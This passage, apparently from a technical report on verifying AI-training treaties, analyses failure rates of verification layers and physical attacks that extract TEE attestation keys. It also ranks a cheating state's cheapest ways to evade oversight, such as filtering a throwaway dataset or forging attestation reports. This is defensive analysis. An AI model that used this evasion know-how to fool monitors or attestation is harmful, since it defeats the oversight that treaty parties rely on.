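| Enough witnesses are honest | No | No | No | Yes |

A state that could solve the elliptic-curve problems could forge training proofs, attestation reports and log heads. Hash-based proofs and post-quantum signatures would remove that danger, but the system would then depend even more on its hash function. For the Commitments, the states could publish two digests of each file, made with unrelated hash functions. A cheater would then need a replacement file that matches both digests.

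Two teams could also write the Verifier's software separately, and the Verifier could accept only what both programs accept. This helps less if the teams make the same mistake, as programmers did with the Fiat–Shamir transformation when they worked from the same incomplete papers.

### Necessary parts and backup layers

The figures here are illustrations, because nobody has measured how often such components fail.

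The claim that a model was trained only on filtered data depends on the Commitments, the proofs, the attestation, the log and the Verifier's software all holding. If each of these five has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9 per cent.

Backup layers, by contrast, make cheating harder, because a cheater has to defeat all of them. In the running example, the proofs and the TEE both cover the training program, so a state that ran a different program would have to defeat both. If each fails independently 5 per cent of the time, both fail together 0.25 per cent of the time.

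Now suppose that one percentage point of each layer's 5 per cent failure rate comes from a shared cause, such as a bug in a library that both checks use. Both layers then fail together 1 per cent of the time. Each also fails separately about 4 per cent of the time, so both fail by coincidence about 0.16 per cent of the time. The total is about 1.2 per cent, nearly five times the figure for independent layers. Halving the separate failure rates would reduce the total only to about 1.04 per cent, so most of the effort should go into removing the shared cause.

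A shared cause of failure does less harm among necessary parts than among parts that back each other up. If all five necessary parts could fail only through the same 1 per cent event, the total chance of failure would be 1 per cent, instead of the 4.9 per cent for independent failures. But the data filter has no backup, because the proofs don't cover it and only the TEE attests to it.

These calculations treat failures as accidents, whereas a cheating state chooses where to attack. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals:

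- Declared models and outputs were generated as claimed.
- The declared models, data and code have the required properties.
- The use of known data centres is fully accounted for.
- No hidden data centres exist.

They point out that a rational cheater picks the subgoal with the lowest chance of detection, so the whole regime's chance of detecting cheating equals that lowest chance. If the chances for the four subgoals were 95, 90, 90 and 40 per cent, the state would build a hidden data centre and face a 40 per cent risk of detection. Better training proofs would not raise that risk. They add that this rule overlooks small violations of several subgoals that add up to a large one.

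### Are RAND's six layers independent?

The RAND paper by Baker and colleagues proposes six "largely independent" layers, each of which could in principle meet all four subgoals alone. Their own tables of weaknesses suggest that the layers fall into groups:

| Layer | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chip suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices and trusted computer clusters |
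| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Jointly vetted devices and, probably, trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who know of a violation and will report it |
| Interviews | Staff who know of a violation and cannot hide it |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted signals |

Taps and sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyse what they record, so a state that corrupted the cluster could defeat both. If the same company made the chips in the cluster and the data centre, a backdoor in those chips could defeat all three technical layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if the state entrusts the secret to a few loyal people, and intelligence agencies may be trying to recruit the same people.

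Suppose, for illustration, that each layer misses a violation 30 per cent of the time. Six independent layers would all miss it 0.07 per cent of the time. If taps and sensors always failed together, and the three personnel layers did too, there would be only three independent chances to detect it, and the figure would be 2.7 per cent. The real degree of dependence is probably somewhere between these two cases, since intercepted signals, for example, do not depend on anybody's loyalty.

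"Largely independent" therefore seems fair when comparing hardware with people, but it seems to overstate the independence of the layers within each group. Baker and colleagues also expect states to be able to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, so for now verification depends mainly on the personnel layers. A poor safety test would undermine every layer, since all of them could correctly confirm that a dangerous model had passed it.

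The paper treats combinations that create new vulnerabilities mostly as a gap in the research, but it warns that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. It recommends vetting and constraining taps and sensors. A tap that can read the traffic between chips could also help someone steal the model.

### One extracted key, many false reports

In 2025, researchers published three cheap physical attacks on TEEs. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

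Battering RAM manipulates the signals on that connection to reach protected memory. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham, the device costs less than 50 euros, works on Intel and AMD servers, and leaves no trace. WireTap only reads the signals, but SecurityWeek reports that it extracted an Intel attestation key within 45 minutes. An attacker could use the key to sign arbitrary reports, according to The Hacker News (2025).

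Those two attacks worked on an older type of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the method to current servers with second-hand equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attack relies on the way server chips encrypt memory, in which the same data at the same location always gives the same ciphertext:

1. To sign a report, the chip picks a secret number k and processes it a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it fetches an entry from a small table.
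2. The attacker builds a dictionary of the encrypted table entries.
3. By matching each fetch against the dictionary, the attacker learns k.
4. The attacker calculates the private key from k and the finished signature.

The key they extracted certifies the keys that sign reports. It came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, and they could use it to sign any report for Intel's two TEE technologies without running any protected code. They also ran AI software on an unprotected machine while presenting an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own.

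Checking chip identifiers limits the damage from an extracted key, because each key belongs to one machine. A state with ten interposers would need about a month of continuous work, plus installation time, to forge reports for 10,000 machines at 45 minutes per machine. But the filter in the running example may run on a single machine, in which case the state would need only one key.

Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. This is defensible in cloud computing, where the operator keeps strangers away from the servers. In AI verification, the operator is the Prover, so the chip makers' guarantees do not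 cover the attacker the Verifier is worried about. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the TEE.fail attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which a state that owns the machine already has.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update. Earlier TEEs in personal computers had stronger encryption but protected only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up that strength to protect up to a terabyte, which large AI models need. Some blockchain services now accept only processors in locations they consider secure. For a treaty, that would mean moving the machine that runs the filter into a room that both states guard.

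Interposers are also a risk to the Prover, because an attacker can install one through the supply chain before delivery. A rival that supplied the servers might use one to steal model weights.

### When an assumption is withdrawn

Some of the assumptions in the table may turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case time to solve a basic logic problem grows exponentially with its size. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it in October.

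Within days, researchers in Bochum used this result to find a faster way to compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, which is how an attacker would recover a private key. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz, gives its expected running time for a b-bit curve as

2^O(b / (log b)^(1/4))

The best earlier general methods took exponential time, or about 2^128 operations for P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve. The new formula shows that the work grows more slowly for very large curves. But the O in the formula leaves out a constant whose value is unknown, so the formula can't be used to calculate the number of operations for P-256. Nobody has publicly recovered a key this way.

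Satoru Kanno analyzed a later algorithm of this type, from Zhejiang University, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*. For P-256, one stage alone would take far more work than the old method, so Kanno saw no reason to change the 128-bit estimate, but did not rule out faster versions.

The weaknesses that led the National Security Agency to urge stronger encryption are more worrying. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that unreleased models had found these weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, and that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, are not affected. Both companies have brought forward their own migration to the first half of 2027.

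Neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected systems, so outsiders have had to guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The National Security Agency's list of algorithms to look for leaves these curves out of its approved set and also names pairing-based cryptography, which Groth16 and Plonk use. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the agency already preferred RSA and the larger curve P-384 before these discoveries. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports experts saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

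Hurst's objection is good, and the public evidence does not settle the matter. But the argument for keeping elliptic curves out of a long treaty's trusted setup now also applies to the signatures used by the treaty's chips and log.

A partial weakness can matter. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, that roughly halves its bits of security. Halving 128 bits of security leaves an attack of about 2^64 steps, which a state could carry out. Longer keys can restore the lost security, but only for signatures made after the change.

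### A cheating state's order of attack

The table below uses the running example before any repairs. Attacks that are cheap and unlikely to be detected come first. This order is a judgement based on the published breaks and the costs above.

| Order | Interface | Attack | Cost | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Filter to training proof | Filter a throwaway dataset and train on another | Almost nothing | Almost none |
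| 2 | Raw data to filter | Put false labels on forbidden documents | Staff time | Low, unless inspectors sample the data |
| 3 | TEE to Verifier | Relay a report, or extract the chip's key and forge one | Software, or about $1,000 of equipment and skilled staff | Low, unless inspectors guard the machine |
| 4 | Proof to Verifier's software | Exploit a missing constraint or a value left out of the hash | Weeks or months of searching | Low, until somebody else finds the flaw |
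| 5 | Training site to log | Train an unlogged branch, or use undeclared machines | Many chips for months | Moderate, through inspections, sensors and staff |
| 6 | Setup to proofs | Steal every participant's secret | A major spying operation | Low afterwards, but very hard to achieve |
| 7 | Log to inspectors | Show a split view | Several compromised witnesses | High, because conflicting signed heads are lasting proof |
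| 8 | Mathematics to everything | Break the curve or the hash function | Unknown | Almost none |

Evidence binding closes the first gap if the chip signs a hash that covers the same data Commitment as the training proof. But a state with the chip's key can compute that hash and sign it without running the filter. So once the Verifier has made the obvious repairs, a cheating state would probably look first at the attesting machine in its own building.

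Relay attacks take even less effort where the protocol allows them. Sardar and colleagues stress that their attacks on attested TLS can work without physical access. By September 2026, they had listed 14 published entries for flaws in this kind of attestation, three rated critical, although some entries describe the same flaw.

After the state has committed to all its batches of training data, the Verifier can choose some at random and, as a backup, run the filter on them again on a jointly guarded computer. This works even if the state has extracted every key in the building. Like the spot checks on training intervals, it would catch widespread cheating but probably miss a handful of forbidden batches among many thousands.

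Three developments could change the order. A guarded room for the filter would move physical attacks well down the list. AI auditors are making software flaws easier to find, which helps both sides, though the state needs only one flaw that the Verifier has missed. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, a state that learned the method could forge proofs, reports and log heads from an office. That attack would then move from the last row of the table to the first.
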